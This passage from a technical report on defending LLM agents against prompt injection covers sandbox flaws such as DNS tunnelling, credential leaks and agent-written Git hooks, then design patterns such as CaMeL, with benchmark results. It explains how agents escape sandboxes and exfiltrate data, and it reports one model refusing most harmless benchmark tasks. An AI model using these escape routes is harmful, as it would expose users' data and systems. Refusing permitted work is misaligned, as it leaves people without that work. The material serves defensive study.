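Docker's president, Mark Cavage, argues in TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes* that agents "break the container model" because developers build a container once and leave it unchanged, while an agent immediately needs to install packages and start databases. Docker sells the alternative, and his argument hardly applies to the sales assistant, whose programs install nothing. A better reason for the sales assistant to use a microVM is that containers share the host's kernel.

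The extra isolation takes more memory and disk space. According to a user's note republished by CIRCL, a Docker sandbox uses 5 to 6 GB of disk and 4 GB of memory, while a container uses tens of megabytes of disk. Twenty such sandboxes running at once would need 80 GB of memory. Much of this space is taken up by the complete development environment in each sandbox, which includes its own Docker container engine. A microVM that only runs Python and draws charts could be far smaller.

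A microVM's isolation also depends on its connections to the host. By mid-November 2026, stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* listed 12 flaws in the product that year, with an average severity of 6.6. Most were in the parts that carry files, network traffic and credentials across the boundary. The worst, rated 9.4, was in folder sharing on macOS and let a hostile program read or change files elsewhere on the host. The list suggests checking the connections to the host first, but it can't show whether Docker Sandboxes is less secure than its competitors, since a vendor that looks for flaws and publishes them will have a longer list.

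WebAssembly is a compact code format that browsers run in a closed environment, and a version of Python exists for it. The sales assistant could send the generated program to the employee's browser and run it there, which keeps it off the company's server. As with generated web pages, though, the code could act on the site as the logged-in employee if the page lets it call the browser's ordinary functions. The page should therefore run the code in a separate frame that has no access to the login, and give it only the table.

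### Files

The safest way to share files is to copy what the program needs into the sandbox. Sharing a live folder is more convenient for coding agents, but it is safe only if the code inside the sandbox can't bypass the restrictions on that folder.

In Docker Sandboxes versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0, code in the sandbox could write to a folder that the user had attached as read-only. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), the product applied the restriction only inside the microVM. The host had shared the folder with full access, and code in the sandbox could reach it by another path. Hostile code can use any path available, but Docker had assumed that code would use the restricted one. The host should enforce read-only access itself, because code inside the sandbox can't change the host's rules.

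Read-only access doesn't keep files secret. Docker offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy of a project and can't change the original. Docker warns that the agent can still read every file in the original folder, including password files that developers keep out of the project's shared history. Developers need to move those files elsewhere before the sandbox starts.

### Network

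Turning off network access may take more than one setting, because computers use the network in ways that a developer may not think of as connections. One is the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a name such as `example.com` into a numerical address. To look up a name, a computer may send it through other servers to the one responsible for that domain. If an attacker owns the domain, code in the sandbox can send data out by including it in the name it looks up.

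Unit 42 used this technique, DNS tunnelling, to get past the code interpreter's sandbox in Amazon's AgentCore. The sandbox was supposed to have no outside network access, but DNS lookups still worked. The mistake was to assume that a lookup only fetches information, when the query also sends some.

Docker made the same mistake in Docker Sandboxes, from version 0.13.0 up to but not including 0.33.0, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026). The product had a list of permitted destinations for web traffic but forwarded every name lookup without consulting it. According to Docker's current documentation, lookups now follow the same policy as connections. That fix suits a sandbox that needs some network access, but if a sandbox needs none, the host should provide no name lookups.

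Limiting the number of DNS lookups is a much weaker fix, because a password fits in a single lookup. The limit would help more against copying out a large customer table, which would take many thousands of lookups because a full domain name can have only about 250 characters.

Docker Sandboxes also failed to block ICMP, the messages computers use to test whether a connection works, after a restart. It blocked them when it first created a sandbox's network, but not when it rebuilt that network. A tester who checked only a new sandbox would have missed this, so network tests should also cover restarts and updates.

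A list of permitted destinations also doesn't control who receives the data there. Docker warns that its default list includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models, and an attacker can have an account with the same cloud company as the victim. A flaw published in October 2026 let code in a Docker sandbox add its own login details to a request that already carried the user's. Some services might then treat the request as coming from the attacker's account, in which case data sent to an approved address would reach the wrong customer.

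### Credentials

A program that has someone's credentials can use them to request data from a cloud service without escaping the sandbox, and the service will treat the request as valid.

Cloud platforms often give running code an identity automatically. On AWS this is a role, a set of permissions that the code holds while it runs. AWS offers a starter toolkit that sets up an AgentCore agent with one command. Unit 42 examined the role that the toolkit creates and found that its permissions covered the stored memory of every agent in the account, every code interpreter, and every container image in the company's registry, the store from which the platform loads its software.

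The interpreters were a particular problem because each runs with its own role, so an agent with few permissions could run code through an interpreter that had more.

To read another agent's memory, an attacker still needed that memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. But Unit 42 found identifiers inside the container images, which the same role could download. Software routinely writes identifiers into settings and logs, so an identifier should never be the only thing protecting the data.

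Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS agreed that the role does not follow the principle of least privilege, under which code gets only the permissions it needs, and said customers should never use it in production. It also added a warning to the documentation. The warning is clear, but it helps only if someone reads it between a successful trial and launch, when the agent already works and nobody has a reason to change its role. A narrow default would also protect customers who miss the warning. Until there is one, operators should write a role for each agent, limited to that agent's own memory, interpreter and image, and look for old trial roles still in use.

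For keys to outside services, a better method is to keep the key out of the sandbox, so that code running there can't steal it. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent sends a request without a key, and a proxy (a program that passes on network traffic) adds the key on the host before forwarding the request.

CVE-2026-136998, found by Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs, caused the proxy itself to leak the key. Docker lets people package an agent's setup as a kit. When a developer approved a kit's use of a service such as GitHub, Docker recorded which addresses could receive the key. But according to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the proxy did not enforce that record for third-party kits. If a later version of the kit named a different address, the proxy sent the key there.

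The attack worked only if a developer had already approved the service and then started the altered kit, which helps explain the moderate severity score of 5.6. But updates are routine, so a developer had little reason to hesitate. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) adds that the security logs did not show that a request had carried a key. The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub.

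Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The proxy now checks the approved addresses each time. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the proxy also treats an approval with no recorded address as no approval, so old or incomplete records fail safely. The magazine PCQuest notes that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. But the logs left out the important fact, so a clean log is poor evidence that a key is safe. Anyone who ran third-party kits on versions 0.43.0 to 0.54 should consider replacing the keys.

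### What the host does with the output

In most of Pillar's findings, the sandbox stayed intact. The agent wrote a file in the project folder, as it was allowed to, and a program outside the sandbox later ran that file or acted on its contents. The earlier attacks with instruction files and Git settings relied on a stranger supplying the dangerous file, but here an agent that has read a stranger's text can write the file itself.

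| What the agent could write | What trusted it outside the sandbox | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The project's copy of Python | Cursor's Python extension, which ran it while looking for installed versions | Fixed in Cursor |
| Git settings, in a folder with an unexpected name | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 |
| Hooks, which are commands that run at set points in an agent's work | Cursor's hook feature | Fixed in Cursor 3.0.0 |
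| Git settings, in a project folder shared with write access | Docker Sandboxes' own Git commands on the host | Fixed in Docker Sandboxes 0.50.0 |

The last row, from stack.watch's list, is the most instructive because Docker Sandboxes had a separate kernel and the attack bypassed it.

Pillar also reported two flaws in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Google accepted both as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit, and Pillar lists no fix for either. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that Google "moved on". Google is right that an attack needs a developer to trust a hostile project first, but Forever's research on the Downloads folder suggests that getting a developer to do so may not be hard.

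Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of hand-off, so it has an interest in finding it important. But vendors fixed most of the flaws, and Docker gives its own users much the same warning, telling them to treat files from a sandbox like a stranger's contribution and review them before use. Reviewing a list of code changes isn't enough, because the list omits the folder where Git keeps its hooks.

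The better repairs don't depend on a person noticing a problem. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says agents must not be able to write to configuration files anywhere, including inside the project. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, and recording which files the agent wrote so that other programs can treat them differently. Docker's private-copy mode also helps, because the agent's changes don't reach the real project until the developer fetches them.

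A sandbox can output more than files. Code in a Docker sandbox can put text on the host's clipboard, and a developer may paste it into a terminal without looking. Agents can also share a store of reusable instructions. An agent that has read hostile text and has write access to the store could leave instructions there for the next agent. Developers should list everything that leaves the sandbox and ask which programs and people will act on it.

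### A sandbox for the sales chart

The sales assistant's program only has to receive a table, draw a picture and stop, so the sandbox rules can be strict. The numbers below are examples for a modest sales table.

| Subject | Rule | How the host enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A copy of one table, with only the rows this employee may see and the columns the chart needs | The database applies the employee's permissions before the sandbox starts |
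| Network | None, including name lookups | The microVM has no network device |
| Credentials | None | The host supplies no passwords, tokens or cloud role |
| Time | 10 seconds | The host stops the whole microVM |
| Memory | 1 GB | The microVM has no more than this |
| Output | One image of 1,200 × 800 pixels | The host reads exactly 2,880,000 bytes and ignores anything else |
| Afterwards | Nothing remains | The host deletes the microVM and its disk |

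The host should start a new microVM for every request, because a reused one could hold a previous employee's table or a program that waits for the next request. Starting a microVM takes time, so the host can keep a few unused ones ready.

The output rule needs the most care. If the program could write an image file in any format and under any name, the host would have to find and interpret the file, and both steps can go wrong. One of the flaws in Docker's list let a hostile sandbox redirect a copying command to files outside the shared folder. The sales assistant can avoid this by having the program return only the colour of each pixel, with no file name and nothing for the host to run. At three bytes per pixel, a 1,200 × 800 image always takes up 2,880,000 bytes, so the host can check the length and create the image file itself.

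Suppose a customer's comment has steered the model into writing a program that tries to steal the customer table and the server's passwords. The microVM contains neither. It has the dates and amounts that the employee was already entitled to see, and it can only send them back to that employee as a picture. The comment isn't in the microVM either, because a chart of monthly sales doesn't need that column.

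The program can still draw a false chart, and neither a sandbox nor a filter can detect this. If an important decision depends on the total, the application should calculate that total separately with code that a developer wrote.

The code could also draw words instead of a chart, such as a notice asking the employee to phone a number and confirm a password. The page should therefore show the picture in a frame labelled as generated content, away from the application's own messages. If the application later gives the picture to a model to describe, the words in it can act as another prompt injection, so the application should treat the picture as untrusted input, like the comment.

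Before launch, the developers can replace the model's program with harmless tests that each try one forbidden action: reading a file outside the input, looking up a domain name, searching for credentials, using too much memory, running too long, or leaving a file for the next request. The sandbox should block every attempt, and the developers should repeat the tests after a restart and after every update to the sandbox software.

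### Agents that need the network and credentials

One objection is that these rules suit code that draws a chart but would make a coding agent useless, because the agent has to download packages, read documentation, contact its model and send finished work to a shared project. If the sandbox blocks these tasks, developers will turn it off and have no protection.

The objection is right about the complete ban, but an agent rarely needs network access and private data at the same time. It can install packages with the network on, before it receives any private code or keys, and then run the tests with the network off. A hostile package may still get in during the first stage, but there will be nothing to steal, and in the second stage it can't send anything out. This works less well when the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package, which happens often.

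The remaining access can go through a broker, a program outside the sandbox that holds the credentials and acts on the agent's requests. Docker's proxy is a simple broker that keeps a hostile program from copying the key, but the program can still use the key through the proxy for as long as the sandbox runs. Docker's handling of SSH keys, which developers use to log in to other machines, has the same limit. The private key stays on the host by default, but any process in the sandbox can request signatures made with it.

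A broker protects more when it offers specific actions instead of general access. It might accept only "propose this change to the project `sales-charts`", then fill in the address and the key itself. Someone has to write and maintain each action, and the agent can do only what they anticipated. These drawbacks are acceptable for the few actions that could do serious damage.

Another answer is to give the agent a token that allows very little and soon expires. Researchers at Stony Brook University gathered some evidence on both properties by publishing 300 container images with decoy keys hidden in them. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that in the first round of 100 images, strangers used half the AWS keys within 51 seconds and all of them within 15 minutes. A one-hour token would have been just as exposed to that first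 use as a longer-lived one.

But about half of the addresses that tried the AWS keys were used only to look up the keys' owners, and most of the cost came later. One OpenAI key sat unused for weeks, then lost its whole balance in a day, about a month after the last image was uploaded. A short lifetime would have prevented that. Narrow permissions also helped, since nobody made a paid request with any of the restricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys. These were automated thieves looking for something to use or resell, though, and an attacker who has targeted one company may be quicker and more interested in what a narrow token can reach. An operator should therefore limit permissions first and treat expiry as a second protection.

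A list of approved destinations is the third partial answer. It works best when it names specific addresses, covers name lookups, and applies to only one task. NVIDIA considers blocking access to arbitrary sites mandatory. When an agent asks for an exception, NVIDIA wants a person to approve each instance, and it rejects the common practice of letting one approval cover every later use. CVE-2026-136998 supports that view, because the developer's approval remained in effect after the setup they had approved changed. Asking every time brings back the problem of tired people approving requests without checking them, so the list has to be complete enough to make exceptions rare.

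Docker points out that an MCP server running on the developer's machine is outside the sandbox, even though the agent inside can call its tools. If the server can delete files or start containers, the agent can too, subject to any policy the organisation has set. CoreBreak showed why the server must check that each call is authorised instead of relying on the model to make only safe calls.

Some jobs are unsafe in any sandbox. An agent that can release software to customers can also release hostile software, and a sandbox can't tell the difference if both releases use the same permitted action. The agent can instead prepare the release without permission to publish it, and a separate job with its own credentials can publish the exact version that a person has reviewed.

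## Which designs keep untrusted text from becoming code?

A sandbox limits the harm that hostile code can do, but it still runs the code. Some designs prevent an attacker's text from determining what runs, even if nobody recognises the attack, but they also limit what the application can do.

### A chart specification instead of a program

The sales assistant's model normally answers "plot monthly sales" with a line of Python. It could fill in a chart specification instead:

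```
{
  "column": "amount",
  "calculation": "total",
  "group_by": "month",
  "region": "all",
  "chart": "line"
}
```

Ordinary program code handles every field the way it handled `chart_type` earlier, using a fixed list of values and prewritten functions. It rejects the whole specification if it finds an unknown value or an extra field. As a result, neither the employee's request nor a customer's comment can add an operation.

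*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an action selector. The model translates a request into one or more predefined actions and doesn't see their results. The arrangement also protects against a dishonest employee, because an attack typed into the request can only produce one of the available charts.

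The chart can still be wrong. The model may choose an average when the employee wanted a total, or hostile text in a sample row may steer it towards the wrong region. The application can reduce this risk by keeping sample rows away from the model and printing the specification above the chart in plain words, such as "Total amount by month, all regions". Every field in the specification also needs a narrow format, because a field such as a free-text title would let an attacker put a message on the employee's screen.

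The main drawback is that some legitimate requests can no longer be fulfilled. The table shows what happens to the legitimate requests from the earlier example of a judge's thresholds, plus one more.

| Request | Result with the chart specification |
|---|---|
| Plot monthly sales | Works |
| Total sales by region, ignoring refunds | Works once a developer adds a filter for refunds |
| Apply the employee's own formula to each row | Lost, unless a developer adds a small formula language |
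| List customer comments about stolen passwords | Lost, because no operation searches text |
| Find out why June was weak | Lost, because each step depends on the result of the last |

A formula language could allow column names, numbers, brackets and the four basic arithmetic operations. The developer's code would split a formula such as `amount - refund` into its parts and calculate the result without running the text as Python. This would take perhaps a few days' work and recover many of the lost formulas. The request about June is much harder to recover, because nobody can list in advance everything an analyst might want to look at.

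If a system sends requests that the specification can't express to a model that writes unrestricted Python, an attacker can reach that model by making such a request. The sandbox that runs the model's code therefore has to be as strict as it would be without the specification.

### Planning before reading

If the employee is honest and the danger is in the table, the assistant can still write unrestricted Python and block most of the attacker's influence by giving the model that writes the code the request and the column names but no rows. The column names still need checking because whoever prepared the table chose them.

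Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this idea to an agent that queries databases and draws charts with Python. Hostile text in the database can't influence the code, because no model reads the query results. But the agent also can't check whether the data answers the question and revise its query if it doesn't. The researchers still recommend running the Python in a sandbox, since a user can type an attack.

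In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern for tasks that require a model to read untrusted text. A privileged model receives the trusted request and chooses the actions. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary program code stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name, but the privileged model never receives the variable's contents. For example, it might output an instruction to send an email to `$ADDRESS`, and the program fills in the address only when it sends the email.

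A hostile instruction can still make the quarantined model return a wrong answer, but it can't make the model do anything else. A wrong answer may be enough for the attack to succeed, for example if it is the attacker's email address.

### How CaMeL attaches permissions to data

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) adds a check for this. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts.

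Suppose an employee asks the sales assistant to email June's total to the supplier who wrote the latest order note. The planner, which is CaMeL's privileged model, sees this request and a description of the available functions. It doesn't see the note. It writes a plan in a restricted version of Python:

```
total = monthly_total("June")
note = read_latest_note()
address = ask_reader("Find the sender's email address", note)
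send_email(to=address, body=total)
```

A custom interpreter then runs the plan:

1. It fetches the total and the note, and attaches a record to each value showing where it came from and who may read it. These records are called capabilities. In this case, the total comes from the sales database and only staff and approved suppliers may read it, while the note comes from an outsider.
2. It gives the note to the quarantined model, which returns an address. The address depends on the note, so the interpreter keeps treating it as an outsider's data.
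3. Before sending the email, it runs a security policy, which is a short Python function. The policy examines the requested action, its arguments and their records, and returns "allow" or "deny". Here it allows the email only if the owner of that address may read the total.

Suppose the note contains a hidden instruction to send the whole customer table to a stranger. The planner never reads the note, so it can't add a line that exports the table. The quarantined model may return the stranger's address, but the policy then blocks the email.

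*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's existing branches runs, but it can't add new ones. If the plan alerts a manager whenever a supplier's note mentions a delay, the supplier can trigger the alert by mentioning one.

This guarantee assumes the request is trustworthy. In NVIDIA's PandasAI case, the attacker typed the request, so a CaMeL planner would have read the attack directly, leaving only the policies and the restricted Python to stop it. An honest employee who pastes in text from a malicious web page creates the same problem. A chart specification therefore protects better against direct injection than CaMeL, which mainly defends against indirect injection.

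Because the plan is complete before anything runs, a program can also check it first. Nikolaou and colleagues built a tool that turns the plan into a finite map of possible steps and checks every path through it against a set of rules. One rule is that nobody may cut a computer off from the network without approval. If a path breaks a rule, the tool reports it so the planner can repair the plan. The tool treats every loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

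### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark tests whether an agent can do its work while someone tries to hijack it. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. In one task, the user asks for feedback on two people's websites, and a hostile page tells the agent to send a link to somebody else. The benchmark measures how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

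Two recent papers compared their own defences with CaMeL. *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with its security policies switched on. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) ran CaMeL with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* | 87.0% | 40.4% | 28.3% | 0.4% |
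| Hu and colleagues | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack in both tests but also lost about half of the tasks. Part of the loss in the second row arose because Hu and colleagues let the planner try only up to three times, to save computing costs, instead of the default ten. They give the result in CaMeL's original paper as about 35%. Each retry also adds delay because it needs another model call.

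CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models, without any data policies, on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. Task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The trend is plausible because writing a good plan in advance takes skill, but two models are not much evidence for it.

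The same team split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each model. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and the rate for GPT-4.1 from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the benchmark could not show a benefit for that model. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still succeed. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

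Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to fix the plan too early. An ordinary agent can add a step after seeing a result, but CaMeL can take that step only if the plan already allows for it. The planner also has to write code for handling a tool's reply before seeing one, so the researchers had to document the format of every reply, which needs doing only once for each set of tools.

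Some failures were harder to notice. When data for the requested dates was missing, a helper agent sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the plan continued with it. The sales assistant could then email May's total as June's. The program should check that the dates it received match those it requested before continuing.

### Wrong data in a correct plan

A fixed plan doesn't guarantee correct data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that attacks that plant false data instead of new instructions succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 23.1% of the time with CaMeL's normal policies. A policy can check where a supplier's account number came from, but it can't detect a false number if the supplier's message is the expected source.

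If a plan has the quarantined model write a program based on an outsider's note and then runs the result, the note can become code without changing the plan. The policy for any function that executes code should therefore reject values derived from an untrusted source. If the product must run such code, only the sandbox protects it.

CaMeL's interpreter can also lose track of a dependency when an untrusted condition decides whether the program sets a value. Suppose a plan starts with `urgent = False` and changes it to `True` only if a customer's note mentions a deadline. If it doesn't, `urgent` may still count as trusted, even though the customer's wording determined its value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formally models such trust labels and includes a theorem on when untrusted data can't influence trusted results. The theorem helps designers, but it doesn't cover an interpreter that tracks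 fewer dependencies than the model does.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap, which arises when one agent delegates work to a second. They ran three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicants' data, which contained a hostile instruction. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

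The repair resembles a parameterised database query. The coordinating agent sends its instruction in one field and the untrusted values in another, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this change, no attack succeeded in the tests, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average. Protecting each agent separately isn't enough, so developers who add a helper agent to a protected system also need this change.

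### Limiting combinations of powers

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The patterns follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from predefined actions and doesn't see the results | Lead to an unwanted choice, if it is in the request |
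| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading anything untrusted | Change what those actions write or send |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for its own document |
| Dual model | A model without tools reads, and another model acts | Corrupt the reader's answer |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values inside the program |
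| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's text before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps before the deletion |

Map-reduce can handle one of the requests that the chart specification can't. To list comments about stolen passwords, the sales assistant gives each comment to a separate model that can answer only yes or no, then displays the matching comments as plain text. A hostile comment can make the model wrongly include it or leave it out, but it can't affect the results for other comments. This design needs one model call per comment, or 10,000 calls for a table with 10,000 comments.

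Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that a team can apply to a design in a few minutes. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. If it needs all three, it must run under human supervision or another reliable check.

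The sales assistant reads customers' comments and private sales figures, so under this rule it shouldn't send anything out or change any records without approval. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems. Meta restricts what this agent reads according to who wrote it, because the agent already has the rule's other two properties. A person reviews material that the filter wrongly excluded. The filter has to be accurate, because any text that gets past it reaches an agent with wide powers.

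An agent can also change its properties during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that uses the internet first, then permanently loses its ability to communicate when it opens internal data. The order matters because hostile text from the web stays in the agent's memory.

Meta's rule works only if the team correctly labels what is sensitive. In NVIDIA's test of Codex, a hostile library made the agent add a pause to a program without using the internet or any secrets. A team that counted only passwords and customer records as sensitive would have approved that agent, so the code an agent edits has to count as a sensitive system too. Developers also have to consider risks across sessions, because one agent can leave hostile text for the next. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other protections.

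More detailed permission systems set rules for each tool instead of counting broad properties. *Kairos* tested one of them, Progent, and reports that it completed 82.1% of AgentDojo's tasks and let 5.4% of attacks succeed. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), neither Progent nor the paper's own system let any attack succeed in the reported runs, although task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points with the paper's system in interactive mode. The results for Progent probably differ because the models and the rules differed. Both papers suggest that permission rules reduce task completion far less than CaMeL does. However, the rules guarantee less, because hostile text can still lead the agent to misuse anything they allow.

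### Can a coding agent work within these limits?

The main objection is that a general coding agent can't plan before it reads, because it finds out what the task involves by opening files, running tests and looking at errors. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues largely accept this. They think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for specific applications instead. In their safest design for a coding agent, the agent sees only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with limits such as 30 characters for a function's name. It loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

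Hu and colleagues planted hostile instructions in the reports for 232 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of problems reported in open-source projects. An undefended agent running GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of the bugs but carried out 97% of the attacks. The same model resisted all 40 attacks in Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's test, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. Complete separation stopped every attack, but the agent fixed no bugs because the model writing the code couldn't learn what was in the bug reports.

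Two groups of researchers have tried relaxing complete separation by letting a little information through. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) allow only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. In their bug-fixing agent, a quarantined model reads the report and fills in a form with the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines. Another model uses the form to write three possible plans. A judge that has read the report chooses one but can return only its number, so the model that writes the repair receives none of the attacker's text.

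An attacker can still use a false report to send it to the wrong file, and the researchers exclude this attack from their guarantee. The design also takes considerable engineering, because someone has to decide which few facts each kind of task needs and create a form for them.

In Hu and colleagues' design, one agent reads the bug report and can send hints in ordinary language, up to 100 characters at each step, to a second agent that does the work. With this defense, the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about as many as without it, at roughly twice the cost. None of the standard attacks succeeded, but 11 of the 232 attacks designed for this system did (4.7%). The researchers reran those 11 five times each and none succeeded, so success seems to depend partly on chance. An attacker who can file many bug reports can still keep trying until one works. Because the hints are free text, the design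 relies on a detector and on short attacks being too weak to work, so it gives up the guarantee that made separation attractive.

Another design lets the agent read and replan freely but fixes its permissions in advance. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which the host sets the permissions before the agent opens the project or runs a command. The host stores them where the model can't change them, so nothing the agent reads later can add to them. Each helper agent can have its own set. This suits how coding agents work much better than a fixed plan does. But an agent with permission to edit the login code can still make a hostile change to it.

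The two bug-fixing designs also don't protect against much of the danger described earlier, because they treat the bug report as untrusted but give the agent that writes the code direct access to the project's files. That is reasonable for a team working on its own reviewed code, but neither design would have helped in the AI Now Institute's demonstration, where the hostile text was in the project itself.
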